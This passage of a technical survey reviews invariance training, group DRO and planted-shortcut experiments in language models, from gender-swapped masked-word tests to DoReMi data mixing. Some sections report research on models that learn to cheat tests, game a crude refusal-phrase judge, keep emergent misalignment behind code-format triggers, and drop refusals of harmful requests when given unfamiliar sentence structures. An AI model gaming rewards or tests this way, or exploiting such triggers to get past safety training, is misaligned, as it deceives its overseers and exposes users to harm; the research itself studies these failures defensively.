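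In the cow example, the game has no equilibrium if the representation keeps only the background. (The calculation does not come from the paper.) The best logit for the animal that the background indicates is then 1.39 in country A and 2.20 in country B. Suppose both countries' classifiers start at 1.74. Updating country A's classifier moves it to 1.04, which brings the average to 1.39. Updating country B's classifier then moves it to 3.36, which brings the average to 2.20. After another round, the classifiers are at −0.58 and 4.98, and they keep moving apart. If the representation keeps only the animal's shape, the best logit is 1.39 in both countries, so training can stop there.

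This argument depends on the classifiers having no size limit. If logits must stay between −10 and 10, the drift ends with country B's classifier at 10 and country A's at −7.23. Their average is then 1.39, which is optimal for country A but not for country B, and the model still uses the background. Ahuja, Shanmugam and colleagues prove that bounded linear classifiers always have an equilibrium, but they guarantee its invariance only if no classifier has reached its limit.

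The researchers also know of no algorithm guaranteed to find an equilibrium in games of this kind. On a version of Colored MNIST with pictures of clothing, training accuracy swung between about 88%, when the averaged classifier relied heavily on colour, and 75%, when it hardly used it. This reliance fell on one environment's turn and rose again on the other's. The researchers stopped training when accuracy was low, using a threshold chosen by looking at the accuracy curve. This rule makes sense only if one already expects training accuracy to fall when the classifier stops using colour.

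With this rule, the better of two versions of the game reached 59.9% test accuracy on the original Colored MNIST, compared with 62.8% for IRMv1 and 10.5% for ERM. On the clothing pictures, the better version reached 70.2% and IRMv1 55.3%. Results also varied much less between runs than with IRMv1.

### Invariant language modelling

Peyrard and colleagues adapt the game by using the main body of a language model as the shared representation $\Phi$. Each environment gets its own output head, the final part of the network, which turns the representation into a logit for every token. The model averages these logits before it converts them into probabilities:

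$$p(\cdot \mid x) = \text{softmax}\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{e=1}^{n} w_e(\Phi(x))\Big)$$

A batch of text from environment $e$ updates $\Phi$ and only that environment's head. The loss is the same as in standard training, there is no $\lambda$ to choose, and the extra computation is negligible.

The experiments continue training two pretrained models, DistilBERT and RoBERTa. Both learn to predict masked (hidden) words in a text from the words on either side. Because neither model generates text, the task is closer to classification with a very large number of labels, and the model never has to continue from its own mistakes.

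Peyrard and colleagues compare their method with standard training and with two partial versions of it. In the first, each environment's head predicts alone. In the second, the heads predict together, as in the full method, but every batch updates all of them.

The first experiment added noise to the training data. One environment consisted of 60,000 clean Wikipedia articles and the other of 60,000 different articles as full web pages, with all their HTML code. These are the perplexities for masked words in other clean articles, where lower is better:

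| Method | DistilBERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 4.71 | 3.93 |
| Separate heads | 4.65 | 3.74 |
| Averaged heads, all updated | 4.66 | 3.79 |
| Invariant training | 4.43 | 3.66 |

Invariant training did best with both models. But the perplexities were 14.43 and 6.71 before any of this training, so most of the improvement came from additional training on Wikipedia. The experiment is also a weak test of robustness, because the test articles come from the same distribution as one of the training environments.

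### Gender bias in masked-word predictions

The second experiment targeted a single correlation. Peyrard and colleagues left one part of a collection of Wikipedia articles unchanged and swapped the gendered terms in the rest, so that "he" became "she" and "actor" became "actress". They then hid gendered terms in test sentences and compared the scores $s_f$ and $s_m$ that the model gave to the female and male versions. If $q = s_f/(s_f+s_m)$ is the female version's share of the two scores, they measure the bias as

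$$1 + q\log_2 q + (1-q)\log_2(1-q)$$

This is one bit minus the entropy of a choice between the two versions. The bias is 0 if the two terms have equal scores and 1 if one of them gets everything. In the table, 25% means that the swapped environment was a quarter of the size of the unchanged one, and 100% that they were equal:

| Method | DistilBERT, 25% | DistilBERT, 100% | RoBERTa, 25% | RoBERTa, 100% |
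|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 0.372 | 0.308 | 0.317 | 0.259 |
| Separate heads | 0.363 | 0.328 | 0.308 | 0.260 |
| Averaged heads, all updated | 0.322 | 0.315 | 0.291 | 0.271 |
| Invariant training | 0.309 | 0.309 | 0.290 | 0.267 |

When the environments are the same size, standard training does as well as invariant training, because the swapped texts cancel the correlation in the pooled data. Invariant training does better when the swapped environment is small, because the correlation then remains. Invariant training doesn't make the models worse at predicting words in general.

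The bias is still large after invariant training. DistilBERT started with a bias of 0.39, the value for a model that always splits its scores 85/15. Training reduced this to 0.309, which corresponds to a split of about 82/18. RoBERTa's split went from 88/12 to about 81/19. These averages include runs with as few as ten training steps, so longer training may reduce the bias further. A score of zero isn't necessarily the right target, since a sentence may contain a name such as Elizabeth, which the swapping left unchanged.

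Part of the advantage at 25% may come from the training schedule. Invariant training draws a batch from each environment in turn, so each swapped text is used four times as often as an unchanged one. This is effectively group reweighting, which accounted for much of group DRO's benefit on several image benchmarks. The version that updates all heads on every batch uses the same schedule, and it achieved about four fifths of the reduction for DistilBERT and nearly all of it for RoBERTa. But it achieved much less at a relative size of 50%, and the version with separate heads gained little at 25% although it also alternates between environments. A comparison with reweighted standard training would have helped to separate the effect of the schedule from that of the invariance objective.

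When developers fine-tune a debiased model for a task such as sentiment classification, stereotypes can return or even grow stronger. *Causal-Debias* (Zhou, Mao and colleagues, 2023) therefore removes bias during fine-tuning instead of beforehand. *Causality for Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, describes the method as a combination of causal interventions and IRM, and suggests that it could be applied in pretraining too. A short companion paper by Mao, Yu and colleagues, *Debiasing Intrinsic Bias and Application Bias Jointly via Invariant Risk Minimization*, also treats bias from pretraining and bias from fine-tuning together. This work also concerns pretrained models that developers adapt to a task, and it is not evidence about long generated answers.

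### Natural text domains as environments

Peyrard and colleagues also used naturally occurring environments. They trained on 11 domains, including patents, court documents and Wikipedia, from The Pile, a large and varied text collection. They measured perplexity on held-out text from these domains and on text from others, such as emails and medical papers. For DistilBERT, invariant training lowered perplexity from 31.52 to 30.32 (about 4%) on the new domains and from 26.02 to 20.25 (22%) on the training domains.

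The larger gain on familiar domains is odd for an invariance method. Giving up unstable clues should slightly lower accuracy on the training domains, as it did on Colored MNIST, and raise it on new ones. Much of the gain therefore probably comes from another effect of the heads or the training schedule. On GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, the average score hardly changed (72.12 with standard training and 72.45 with invariant training).

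Another test used English and Farsi Wikipedia articles as the two environments. Training lowered the multilingual model's perplexity on a mixed test set from 14.56 to 6.44, even though the languages share almost no vocabulary, which might have left no stable correlation to learn. Peyrard and colleagues suggest that the representation may have learned to recognise each language and treat it separately. If so, this is a case of the overlap problem, in which a model that can identify the environment can satisfy the invariance condition without dropping any correlations.

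Across all experiments with matched settings, the estimated probability that invariant training beats standard training is 0.74, but the probability that it beats the version with averaged heads that all update together is only 0.63. The experiments used small language models, and large ones might behave differently.

### Toxicity filters for generated text

Developers can also use invariance to make a classifier more reliable without changing the generator. *An Invariant Learning Characterization of Controlled Text Generation*, by Zheng, Shi and colleagues (2023), studies this approach for toxic text. A language model generates several answers to a prompt, and a classifier filters out the toxic ones. Other methods use such a classifier to steer word choice during generation, but the paper tests only filtering.

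Users' prompts determine what text the classifier has to classify. If toxic comments in an internet forum tend to contain grammatical errors, a classifier trained on the forum may learn to rely on those errors and miss toxic text that a language model generates without them. Steering could cause a further shift by changing the text as the model generates it, though the experiments do not measure this.

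Zheng and colleagues trained BERT classifiers on comments from CivilComments, mainly with V-REx, an alternative to IRMv1 that penalises differences in loss between environments:

$$\sum_{e} R^e(f) + \beta \cdot \text{Var}\big(R^1(f), \dots, R^m(f)\big)$$

In the first experiment, a special token was added to the comments so that it agreed with the toxicity label in 90% of comments in one environment and 99% in the other. V-REx classifiers performed better than ERM classifiers when this relationship changed in the test data. In a more natural version, GPT-3 rewrote comments to include grammatical mistakes, choosing the toxic comments in the training data and the non-toxic ones in the test data. One environment contained comments with many errors, and the other contained comments with few. ERM classified 6% of the test comments correctly, and V-REx with its strongest penalty classified 16%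 correctly.

The researchers then tested the classifiers on text that GPT-3 had generated, with toxicity labels from human annotators. Half of the test examples continued sentences from the web. The other half came from a template that asked for a controversial or offensive statement by a person in a given profession. Here nobody knew which spurious correlations mattered, so the researchers tried several ways of dividing the training comments:

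- by date
- by how many identity groups, such as religions or ethnicities, the annotators had marked as mentioned
- by the predictions of a model that saw only scrambled words
- by the predictions of a model that saw only information about the comment, such as the identity labels
- at random, as a control

The two divisions based on predictions use an idea similar to EIIL's. A model without access to the real signal has to rely on spurious ones, so its predictions show how strongly these are present in each comment. The hope is that comments with similar predictions contain similar spurious correlations.

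When Zheng and colleagues chose the penalty weight by holding out one part of the training data, no invariance method improved significantly on ERM. They then chose it using labelled samples of the generated text, which developers often would not have. The methods still brought no significant gain on the continued sentences, but V-REx with the last of the model-based divisions lowered the loss on the template text from 1.02 to 0.69.

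Even this gain may not improve a filter much, because a filter that rejects text scoring above a fixed threshold improves only if the classifier moves some texts to the correct side of that threshold. Most of the gain seems to come from more realistic confidence, since the gap between the classifier's confidence and its accuracy fell from 0.32 to 0.21. The F1 score rose only from 0.14 to 0.18, with a standard deviation of 0.11 over five runs, and accuracy was similar across methods.

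In all these tests, the invariance objective changed only the classifier, so GPT-3 would have been just as likely to write toxic text before filtering. Zheng and colleagues mention applying invariance to the design of language models as future work.

### An invariance penalty on a text generator

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Context-Invariant Safety Alignment for Large Language Models*, apply an invariance penalty, V-REx, to Qwen-2.5-14B, a text generator with 14 billion parameters. They cite earlier work on group invariant learning in preference training, so theirs is not the first attempt of this general kind. Comparable evidence for IRMv1's gradient penalty on text generators is hard to find.

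Each environment is a different way of asking the same thing. A harmful request might appear as a multiple-choice question about the safe response, or inside a story designed to make the model comply. The model should behave safely in both cases. Moral dilemmas and school mathematics problems also appear in several versions. The model writes whole answers and receives a reward for each, and the risk in an environment is the negative of the average reward. Rewarding whole answers avoids the problems that teacher forcing causes in long answers.

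The rewards are not equally trustworthy, however. A simple rule can mark a multiple-choice answer, whereas open-ended answers to the safety and moral questions need another model as judge, and that judge may reward superficial features. The symmetry of V-REx then becomes a problem. With risks $R_a$ for the easily checked version and $R_o$ for the open-ended one, the objective is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(R_a + R_o) + \tfrac{\lambda}{4}(R_a - R_o)^2$$

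If the risks are 0.1 and 0.5 and $\lambda$ is above 2.5, making the model slightly worse at the easy version lowers the objective, because the penalty falls as the gap between the risks closes, whichever risk changes.

Wang and colleagues replace the penalty with $(R_o - R_a)^2$ and treat $R_a$ as a constant when computing its gradient. The penalty can now only move the open-ended risk towards the easily checked one. It also raises the open-ended risk when open-ended rewards look suspiciously high.

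They compared both penalties with reinforcement learning alone, using the same sets of prompts. A set counts as correct only if the model gets every version right. These are the percentages of correct sets on new prompts, which the researchers had produced with different models and procedures from the training prompts:

| Training | Safety | Moral dilemmas | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning alone | 13.7 | 14.7 | 40.7 |
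| With V-REx | 8.8 | 3.7 | 42.5 |
| With the one-sided penalty | 60.8 | 47.8 | 61.1 |

V-REx worsened results on safety and moral dilemmas, where rewards are unreliable, and slightly improved them on mathematics, where most answers can be checked automatically. The one-sided penalty greatly improved results on all three tasks. With a second reinforcement-learning algorithm, the one-sided penalty again improved results on safety and moral dilemmas, but the mathematics score fell from 54.9% to 51.3%.

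Wang and colleagues also replaced the judge for open-ended answers with a crude rule that rewarded phrases such as "I am sorry". The model trained without a penalty learned to earn this reward but did badly when a stricter judge assessed its safety. The one-sided penalty largely prevented this because the researchers had specified in training which version of each question to trust, information that ordinary IRM neither needs nor uses.

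Invariance training has helped most clearly when researchers already knew which feature a model should ignore and built the environments around it, as in the experiments with swapped gender terms, planted tokens and reworded requests. When the environments were existing divisions of the data, such as text domains or comment dates, the gains were small, absent or hard to attribute to invariance. But a developer who can produce altered texts for these environments can often produce enough to balance the data, and in the gender experiment standard training on balanced data worked just as well.

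## Shortcuts planted in the fine-tuning data of text generators

Several research groups have planted shortcuts in the fine-tuning data of language models and then checked the models' written answers. As in Colored MNIST, the experimenters know what the shortcut is and how often it holds. Most of these experiments compare standard training methods or test remedies that target the unwanted feature directly.

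### Supervised fine-tuning and preference training on the same data

*Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) compared supervised fine-tuning with two preference methods: direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs pairs of answers, and Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), which learns from single answers marked as good or bad. The researchers applied each method to Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters. They used nine planted patterns, each in a version where 10% of the examples followed the pattern and a version where 90% did.

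Some patterns added something unnecessary to every correct answer, such as a date in answers about a document or the word "number" in solutions to mathematics problems. Others narrowed the range of correct answers. In one, every mathematics problem had an answer between 1 and 5. A problem about baseball cards, for example, ended with an instruction to divide the result by 20. In another pattern, the preferred reply to questions about a document was always "no answer".

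These are the accuracies on ordinary test questions, averaged over the three models, with the 10% version first and the 90% version second:

| Task and pattern | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, needless word | 55.1 → 56.7 | 77.5 → 78.1 | 80.2 → 80.7 |
| Mathematics, answers from 1 to 5 | 53.8 → 64.3 | 78.7 → 77.9 | 80.0 → 75.1 |
| Documents, needless word | 46.6 → 46.9 | 30.5 → 30.7 | 31.1 → 30.6 |
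| Documents, needless date | 39.9 → 42.3 | 31.1 → 30.2 | 30.4 → 31.7 |
| Documents, answer late in the text | 43.9 → 32.0 | 30.5 → 30.1 | 30.2 → 29.0 |
| Documents, always "no answer" | 46.5 → 10.8 | 30.9 → 28.4 | 30.7 → 20.0 |
| Instructions, three-word vocabulary | 38.5 → 32.9 | 40.1 → 37.1 | 38.4 → 39.9 |

The preference methods were 11 to 26 points more accurate than supervised fine-tuning on mathematics. Supervised fine-tuning was more accurate on questions about documents, except when 90% of the preferred replies were "no answer" and its accuracy fell sharply. Nearly every model scored close to zero on the two remaining instruction tasks, so those scores are weak evidence about any method.

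Most of the differences between methods were already there when only 10% of the examples followed the pattern, so the shortcut probably didn't cause them. Needless words and dates changed accuracy by at most 2.4 points. Supervised fine-tuning used a learning rate about seven times as high as DPO's and four times as high as KTO's, and it went through the data three times, compared with once for KTO. The preference methods may have held up partly because they changed the models less.

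A shortcut in generated text can also leave accuracy unchanged. A classifier that relies on a misleading background gives the wrong label, but a text generator can add a pointless date to an otherwise correct answer. Shuieh and colleagues scored whether the answers were correct, not how often they contained the planted word or date.

### Sentence structure as a shortcut

A shortcut can also be more abstract than a particular word. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) studied syntactic templates, which are sequences of parts of speech such as adverb, verb, name, verb. "Where is Paris located?" follows this template, and so does the meaningless "Quickly sit Paris clouded?". In their illustration, a model answers "France" to both.

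To plant such a shortcut, they took pairs of related names from Wikipedia, such as a place and its country or a work and its genre, and gave each kind of relation a sentence template of its own. They then fine-tuned OLMo-2 models of three sizes on 21,606 of these sentences. For the test, they changed the wording within a template, or put a pair into a template that belonged to a different domain. The table gives the percentage of correct completions for the instruction-tuned models, first in the pair's usual domain and then in another domain's template:

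| Wording | 1 billion parameters | 7 billion | 13 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 93 → 42 | 92 → 51 | 94 → 40 |
| Synonyms | 91 → 40 | 91 → 43 | 93 → 42 |
| Antonyms | 90 → 41 | 90 → 49 | 93 → 56 |
| Paraphrase with a new structure | 53 → 44 | 75 → 63 | 84 → 50 |

With the wording used in training, accuracy fell by 41 to 54 points when the template came from another domain, and the largest model did no better than the smallest. Substituting antonyms made little difference as long as the sentence structure stayed the same, even though the antonyms changed the sentence's meaning.

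Part of the drop may be due to the design. Shaib and colleagues wrote every template to mean only "is related to", so the structure was the only part of the wording that could indicate whether the model should name a country or a genre. A model that follows the structure is therefore using the best clue available.

The researchers also looked for the effect in existing models, using prompts from a public instruction-tuning collection. On a sentiment task, OLMo-2-7B scored 85% with synonyms in familiar templates and 48% in unfamiliar ones. GPT-4o scored 69% and 36%. But the researchers counted a template as familiar for an example if the model had answered correctly with its original wording. A template that failed in its original wording will often fail with synonyms too, whatever the reason, so some gap is to be expected. OLMo-2 was the only model known to have trained on these data.

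This sentiment task, like the sentence-pair task in the same comparison, is classification in the form of text, because the only correct answers are three fixed labels. The researchers also tested news summarisation, which is a true generation task.

Such shortcuts can also weaken safety training. OLMo-2-7B refused 40% of 1,000 harmful requests. When Shaib and colleagues added a phrase whose structure was typical of a different kind of training data, refusals fell to 2.5% in the most extreme case. Phrases from mathematics data, however, increased refusals in eight of ten variants. Shaib and colleagues recommend more varied sentence structures within each domain, which would break the correlation in the data much as group balancing does.

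### Replacing events with letters

If a developer knows which part of a prompt should not matter, one option is to remove it. Gui and Ji (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in LLMs via Causality-Aware Post-Training*, do this for logic problems. A language model may answer such a problem from what it knows about the things mentioned instead of from the stated rules. Their method has four steps:

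1. A second language model, GPT-4o-mini, identifies the events in each problem, guided by two or three examples from people. An event might be "husbands set the alarm".
2. It replaces each event with a placeholder, and the program assigns a random capital letter to each placeholder.
3. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on the rewritten problems, usually with the reasoning steps as well as the answer.
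4. In use, new problems go through the same rewriting before the model sees them.

Because the letters are random, they carry no information about the answer, and the model has to rely on the structure of the problem. Gui and Ji fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B on PrOntoQA, a set of deduction problems. They tested it on ordinary problems, on problems with swapped events that conflict with common sense, and on problems with meaningless strings in place of the events. These are the accuracies of models that wrote out their reasoning:

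| Training data | Ordinary | Swapped events | Meaningless strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 examples, original text | 99.5% | 70.8% | 79.0% |
| 100 examples, letters | 87.5% | 82.5% | 81.0% |
| 90% of the dataset, original text | 100% | 74.0% | 83.8% |
| 90% of the dataset, letters | 99.5% | 93.0% | 96.8% |

On swapped events, more data barely improved the standard method but improved the model trained on letters by more than 10 points. Gui and Ji write that rewriting lowers performance on ordinary problems by at most 3%. This is true with most of the dataset, but with 100 examples, rewriting lowered performance on PrOntoQA by 11 to 12 points.

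The model must answer yes or no, so PrOntoQA is also classification in text form, even when the model writes its reasoning first. The same is true of CLadder, the causal-reasoning benchmark that Gui and Ji also used. To use the method, the developer doesn't need to know which events are misleading, but must know that the events are irrelevant to the correct answer. They are irrelevant in formal logic, but a question like "What do cows eat?" would be impossible to answer if "cows" were replaced with a letter.

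### Inoculation prompting

Wichers and colleagues, whose dialogues about greatest common divisors trained a model to agree with its users, take the opposite approach with inoculation prompting. The developer leaves the unwanted behaviour in the training answers and adds an instruction requesting it, such as "Behave as if the above solution is correct", to every training prompt. After supervised fine-tuning, the developer removes the instruction.

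With the instruction in place, the model already expects the unwanted behaviour, so the training answers give it less reason to change. Wichers and colleagues describe this with a simple approximation:

$$T_{\text{after}} - T_{\text{before}} = k\,\big(T^{*} - T_{\text{prompted}}\big)$$

$T_{\text{before}}$ and $T_{\text{after}}$ measure how strongly the model shows a trait without the instruction, before and after training. $T_{\text{prompted}}$ is the trait's strength in the original model with the instruction, and $T^{*}$ is its strength in the training answers. The constant $k$ is the share of the learned change that carries over when the instruction is removed.

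Suppose a model agrees with wrong solutions 40% of the time, and the training answers always agree. Ordinary training would raise the rate to 100%. If the instruction alone raises the rate to 90%, training can add only 10 more points, and with $k = 1$ the final rate without the instruction is 50%. In a test with 32 combinations of traits and instructions, Wichers and colleagues found values of $k$ close to 1.

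The formula also predicts that an instruction that brings out a desired trait along with the unwanted one will leave less of the desired trait to learn. When the researchers trained GPT-4.1 mini on answers that were both playful and brief, inoculating against brevity preserved almost all of the playfulness. When the answers were empathetic and playful, inoculating against playfulness also prevented the model from learning empathy, presumably because playful answers tend to be warm.

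In one experiment with a conventional spurious correlation, Wichers and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B Instruct to rate restaurant reviews from 0 to 4. The answer is a single digit, so this is classification again. In training, reviews that mentioned the ambience always had a rating of 3 or 4, and the others always had 0, 1 or 2. The test data reversed this. The best inoculation prompt recovered most of the accuracy lost to the correlation, on average over at least ten runs. Instructions that named the wrong feature, such as food or shoe size, worked much worse.

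The other three experiments involved longer answers: the divisor dialogues, computer programs, and replies to Reddit posts. In the programming experiment, every training solution cheated by returning a visible test's expected value. Training with two of the four inoculation prompts still produced a model that wrote correct programs more often than the original model did.

Developers must know the unwanted behaviour in advance and be able to elicit it with words. The instructions that elicit it most strongly from the original model usually work best. In four of five cases, the correlation between the strength of elicitation and the success of the inoculation was between 0.57 and 0.90. The fifth case was a base model that did not follow the instruction. Small changes of wording can also matter. In the divisor dialogues, "Respond as if the above solution is correct" worked far less well than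 the version with "Behave".

### Inoculation adapters and concept ablation

Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, replace the instruction with trained weights. A low-rank adapter is a small set of additional weights that developers can attach to a model and remove again. The method trains two of them:

1. The first adapter learns only the unwanted trait, from data that can come from an unrelated source.
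2. The developer attaches this adapter, keeps it fixed, and trains a second adapter on the actual task data, which show both the desired and the unwanted trait.
3. The developer discards the first adapter and uses the model with the second.

The fixed adapter already accounts for the unwanted trait in the data, so there is less pressure on the second adapter to learn it. To check this explanation, Riché and colleagues tried a random adapter of the same magnitude, which had about as little effect as ordinary fine-tuning. An adapter for an unrelated trait had some effect, but much less than one for the unwanted trait.

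Adapters can handle behaviour that no instruction elicits. In one experiment, researchers trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on 50,000 French answers encoded with a letter-shifting cipher. They wanted the model to learn to answer in French but not to use the cipher. Inoculation prompting failed because the original model could not use the cipher on request. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model began to write encoded French, which scored above 0.20 for quality once decoded, compared with almost zero after 5,000 examples. With an inoculation adapter, the model learned to answer in French without reliably learning the cipher, although the training data contained no unencoded French.

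Across nine experiments, the simple adapter strongly suppressed unwanted traits but lost more of the desired ones than inoculation prompting did. Two gated variants, which learn how strongly to apply the first adapter to each token, kept more of the desired traits but suppressed the unwanted ones less. On average, the three variants offered the best trade-offs of the methods tested, but the confidence intervals were too wide to establish how large the advantage was. The developer needs data that demonstrate the unwanted trait by itself, which may be hard to obtain for a shortcut closely tied to the task.

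Concept ablation fine-tuning, a 2025 method by Casademunt and colleagues, works on a model's internal activations. Riché and colleagues describe it and use it as a baseline. The developer first fine-tunes the model and compares its activations before and after. The main directions of change are candidates for concepts the model has learned. A person or another language model then reads the texts that most strongly activate each direction and selects the directions that represent the unwanted concept.

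The model is then fine-tuned again with these directions removed from its activations. If the columns of a matrix $Q$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the unwanted directions, each activation vector $h$ becomes

$$h - QQ^{\top}h$$

Removing the unwanted direction (1, 0) from the activation (3, 4) leaves (0, 4). The removal also applies to the gradients, so training cannot use the unwanted directions to lower the loss. The developer no longer removes these directions when the model is used.

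Here the developer only has to recognise the shortcut among the candidate directions, not predict it before training, provided the network represents the shortcut as a direction. This is closer to IRM's original aim of discovering which correlations to drop, but it uses human judgement instead of environments.

In their version of concept ablation, Riché and colleagues took the directions from the inoculation adapter instead of a model fine-tuned on the task. They examined the five main directions in each of three layers, using responses to 512 prompts, and removed a direction if a language-model judge rated its relevance to the unwanted concept at 70 or more out of 100. Concept ablation gave worse trade-offs than the adapters on average over the nine experiments. On the three traits that were hard to elicit with a prompt, it did slightly better than inoculation prompting. Because the directions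 came from a different source, these results may not match those of the original method.

### No comparison with IRM or group DRO

The main experiments of Gui and Ji, and of Shuieh, Shaib, Wichers, Riché and their colleagues, do not include IRM or group DRO, although Gui and Ji cite IRM, and Riché and colleagues cite both. The results are therefore evidence that other remedies can work, but not that IRM and group DRO fail.

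In several of these experiments, the older methods would have lacked the data they need. The restaurant reviews can be divided into four groups by whether they mention the ambience and whether the rating is high. Two of these groups are empty in training, and there is no second environment in which the correlation is weaker. In the adapter experiments, every training answer is meant to show both traits. Inoculation can help in such cases because a description or demonstration of the unwanted behaviour takes the place of the missing counterexamples.

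A comparison would have been possible in other cases. Shuieh and colleagues left 10% of the examples without the planted pattern even in their stronger version. In one of Wichers and colleagues' programming experiments, half the solutions were correct and half were cheats. Groups are normally hard to define for text, but a planted pattern makes them obvious. Group-robust forms of preference training also exist, so a developer could have tested them on the same pairs of answers.

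### Behaviour that returns in certain contexts

A remedy may make a behaviour disappear from ordinary tests without removing it from the model. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found this with emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow kind of bad answer, such as insecure code, starts to behave badly on unrelated subjects. The remedies they tested were mixing in harmless data, training on harmless data afterwards, and inoculation prompting. They did not test IRM or group DRO.

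GPT-4o fine-tuned on a mix of insecure code and harmless examples gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of ordinary questions, even when 90% of the examples were insecure code. When the researchers asked for answers in a code-like format, the rate was 25.0%, and it was still 22.3% with only 20% insecure code. The harmless examples had taught the model to behave well in conversations that resembled them, but the format of the code examples still triggered misaligned answers. IRM has a related weakness when a text reveals its source.

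Inoculation prompting had a similar result. The behaviour disappeared under standard tests but returned with the inoculation prompt, and also with harmless prompts of a similar form, including some with the opposite meaning. This happens because training links the behaviour to the instruction. According to *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026), a prompt brings back more of the behaviour when the model's internal state is closer to its state under the inoculation prompt. This similarity predicts the effect better than comparing only the text of the prompts.

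Dubiński and colleagues still consider the remedies potentially useful, because they often reduce the behaviour even when a trigger is present. The effect was also smaller when the training answers came from the model itself or included reasoning, though it didn't vanish. Dubiński and colleagues note that Anthropic has used inoculation prompting in reinforcement learning, and these conditions are closer to that setting.

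In 2026, Riché and Warncke made the more basic criticism that any fixed training prompt can make traits depend on that prompt. Some of inoculation's apparent success would then come from the change of prompt between training and testing. In Wichers and colleagues' controls, unrelated instructions worked much worse than relevant ones, which is evidence against this being the full explanation. But a partial effect could explain why inoculation sometimes suppresses desired traits too.

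Inoculation adapters are partly a reply to this objection. The developer removes the first adapter before use, so no prompt can reactivate it. Riché and colleagues tested the models from three of their nine experiments with prompts that negated the inoculation prompt, copied its structure, shared its keywords or referred to the subject of the training data. Inoculation prompting left clear triggers. The simple adapter added no detectable triggers, while the gated variants added some weaker ones, especially the variant that best preserved the desired traits.

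Riché and colleagues also had another language model search for triggers in 20 conversations with each model it audited. The prompts it found did not make the models trained with the simple adapter or the first gated variant significantly more misaligned than the original model. They call this weak evidence, and a search this small could easily miss a rare trigger.

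## Group-robust weighting in language-model training

Researchers have applied group-robust weighting to text generators at several stages of training, from the choice of pretraining data to reinforcement learning. Most of this work aims for even performance, meaning that no group has a much higher loss than the others. Work on benchmarks such as Waterbirds aimed instead to make models independent of a spurious feature. A model can have either property without the other. For example, a model that agrees with every user relies on a spurious feature, the user's opinion, but might have the same error rate in English and in French.

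### Topics

Oren and colleagues started from a problem with mixed training data. A language model trained only on Yelp reviews had a perplexity of 32 on other reviews, but one trained on 10% reviews and 90% news had a perplexity of 43, because standard training favours the more common kind of text.

Their method, topic CVaR, first sorts the sentences into topics with latent Dirichlet allocation, a statistical method that infers topics from the words that tend to occur together. It then gives more weight to the topics with the highest excess loss, up to a limit. If $p_{\text{train}}(z)$ is the share of topic $z$ in the training data, its new share $p(z)$ must satisfy

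$$\alpha\, p(z) \le p_{\text{train}}(z)$$

With $\alpha = 0.2$, no topic can grow to more than five times its original share. Suppose three topics make up 10%, 30% and 60% of the data, listed from the highest excess loss to the lowest. The worst-case mixture is then 50% the first topic and 50% the second, with none of the third. A cluster of odd sentences with 0.1% of the data could get at most 0.5% of the weight, whereas group DRO could give it all the weight.

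Topic CVaR lowered perplexity on reviews by 5.5 points, reversing half of the increase caused by including news in the training data. It also lowered perplexity by 4 points on TripAdvisor hotel reviews, which were not in the training data.

Some of this gain may come only from the model assigning a higher probability to reviews. Suppose a model has learned the distribution of each kind of text perfectly but gives reviews a probability of only 10%. This adds 2.30 to the loss on each review sentence, compared with 0.69 if the probability were 50%. Over a 12-word sentence, the difference is 0.13 per word, about the same as a fall in perplexity from 43 to 37.5. (This calculation is not from the paper.) Such a gain is useful to anyone who works with reviews, but it is weak evidence about shortcuts.

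### Data sources

The same idea can set the proportions of web pages, books, code and other sources in pretraining data. Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023), in *DoReMi*, use small models to choose the mixture for a large one:

1. They train a small reference model with standard training on an initial mixture.
2. They train a second small model, the proxy, with group DRO. The groups are the data sources, and each group's loss is the excess loss relative to the reference model.
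3. They average the group weights over the whole run and discard the proxy. The averaged weights become the proportions of a new dataset, on which they train the large model with the usual next-token loss.

The large model therefore minimises the usual average loss over a different mixture of text, without using group DRO itself.

The group DRO algorithm requires nonnegative losses, so Xie and colleagues clip a token's excess loss to zero wherever the proxy does better than the reference. If the proxy's loss is 0.2 higher on half of a source's tokens and 0.2 lower on the other half, the average excess loss is zero before clipping and 0.1 after. A source can therefore gain weight because the two models' losses often differ on its tokens, even if neither model is better overall.

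Averaging the weights over the run is also important, because the weights at a single moment could be a poor guide to a good mixture. With the step size that Xie and colleagues use, if one source's clipped excess loss stays 0.01 above another's for 500 steps, the ratio of its weight to the other's grows by a factor of about 150, ignoring a small smoothing term.

In the main experiment, the reference and proxy models had 280 million parameters and the large model had 8 billion. Training the two small models took 8% as much computation as training the large one. The data came from the 22 sources of The Pile, and the new mixture was very different from the default:

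| Source | Default share | DoReMi share |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages from Common Crawl | 11.2% | 60.6% |
| YouTube subtitles | 0.4% | 5.0% |
| Wikipedia | 9.2% | 7.0% |
| GitHub | 4.3% | 1.8% |
| PubMed Central | 10.7% | 0.5% |

On five question-answering and text-completion tasks, average accuracy was 6.5 points higher than with the default mixture. The model reached the default model's final accuracy after 75,000 training steps instead of 200,000. Perplexity fell on all 22 sources, including those that had lost most of their share of the mixture. Xie and colleagues suggest that very predictable text needs few examples, and that very unpredictable text is close to what an untrained model already predicts. Developers could cut both and train more on the sources in between, which also help the model with the other sources.

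The gains were smaller on a second dataset, which was used to train the GLaM language model and has only eight sources. After one round of DoReMi, accuracy was about the same as with equal shares for all sources. After a second round, which started from the first round's mixture, accuracy matched that of a mixture other researchers had tuned on the test tasks.

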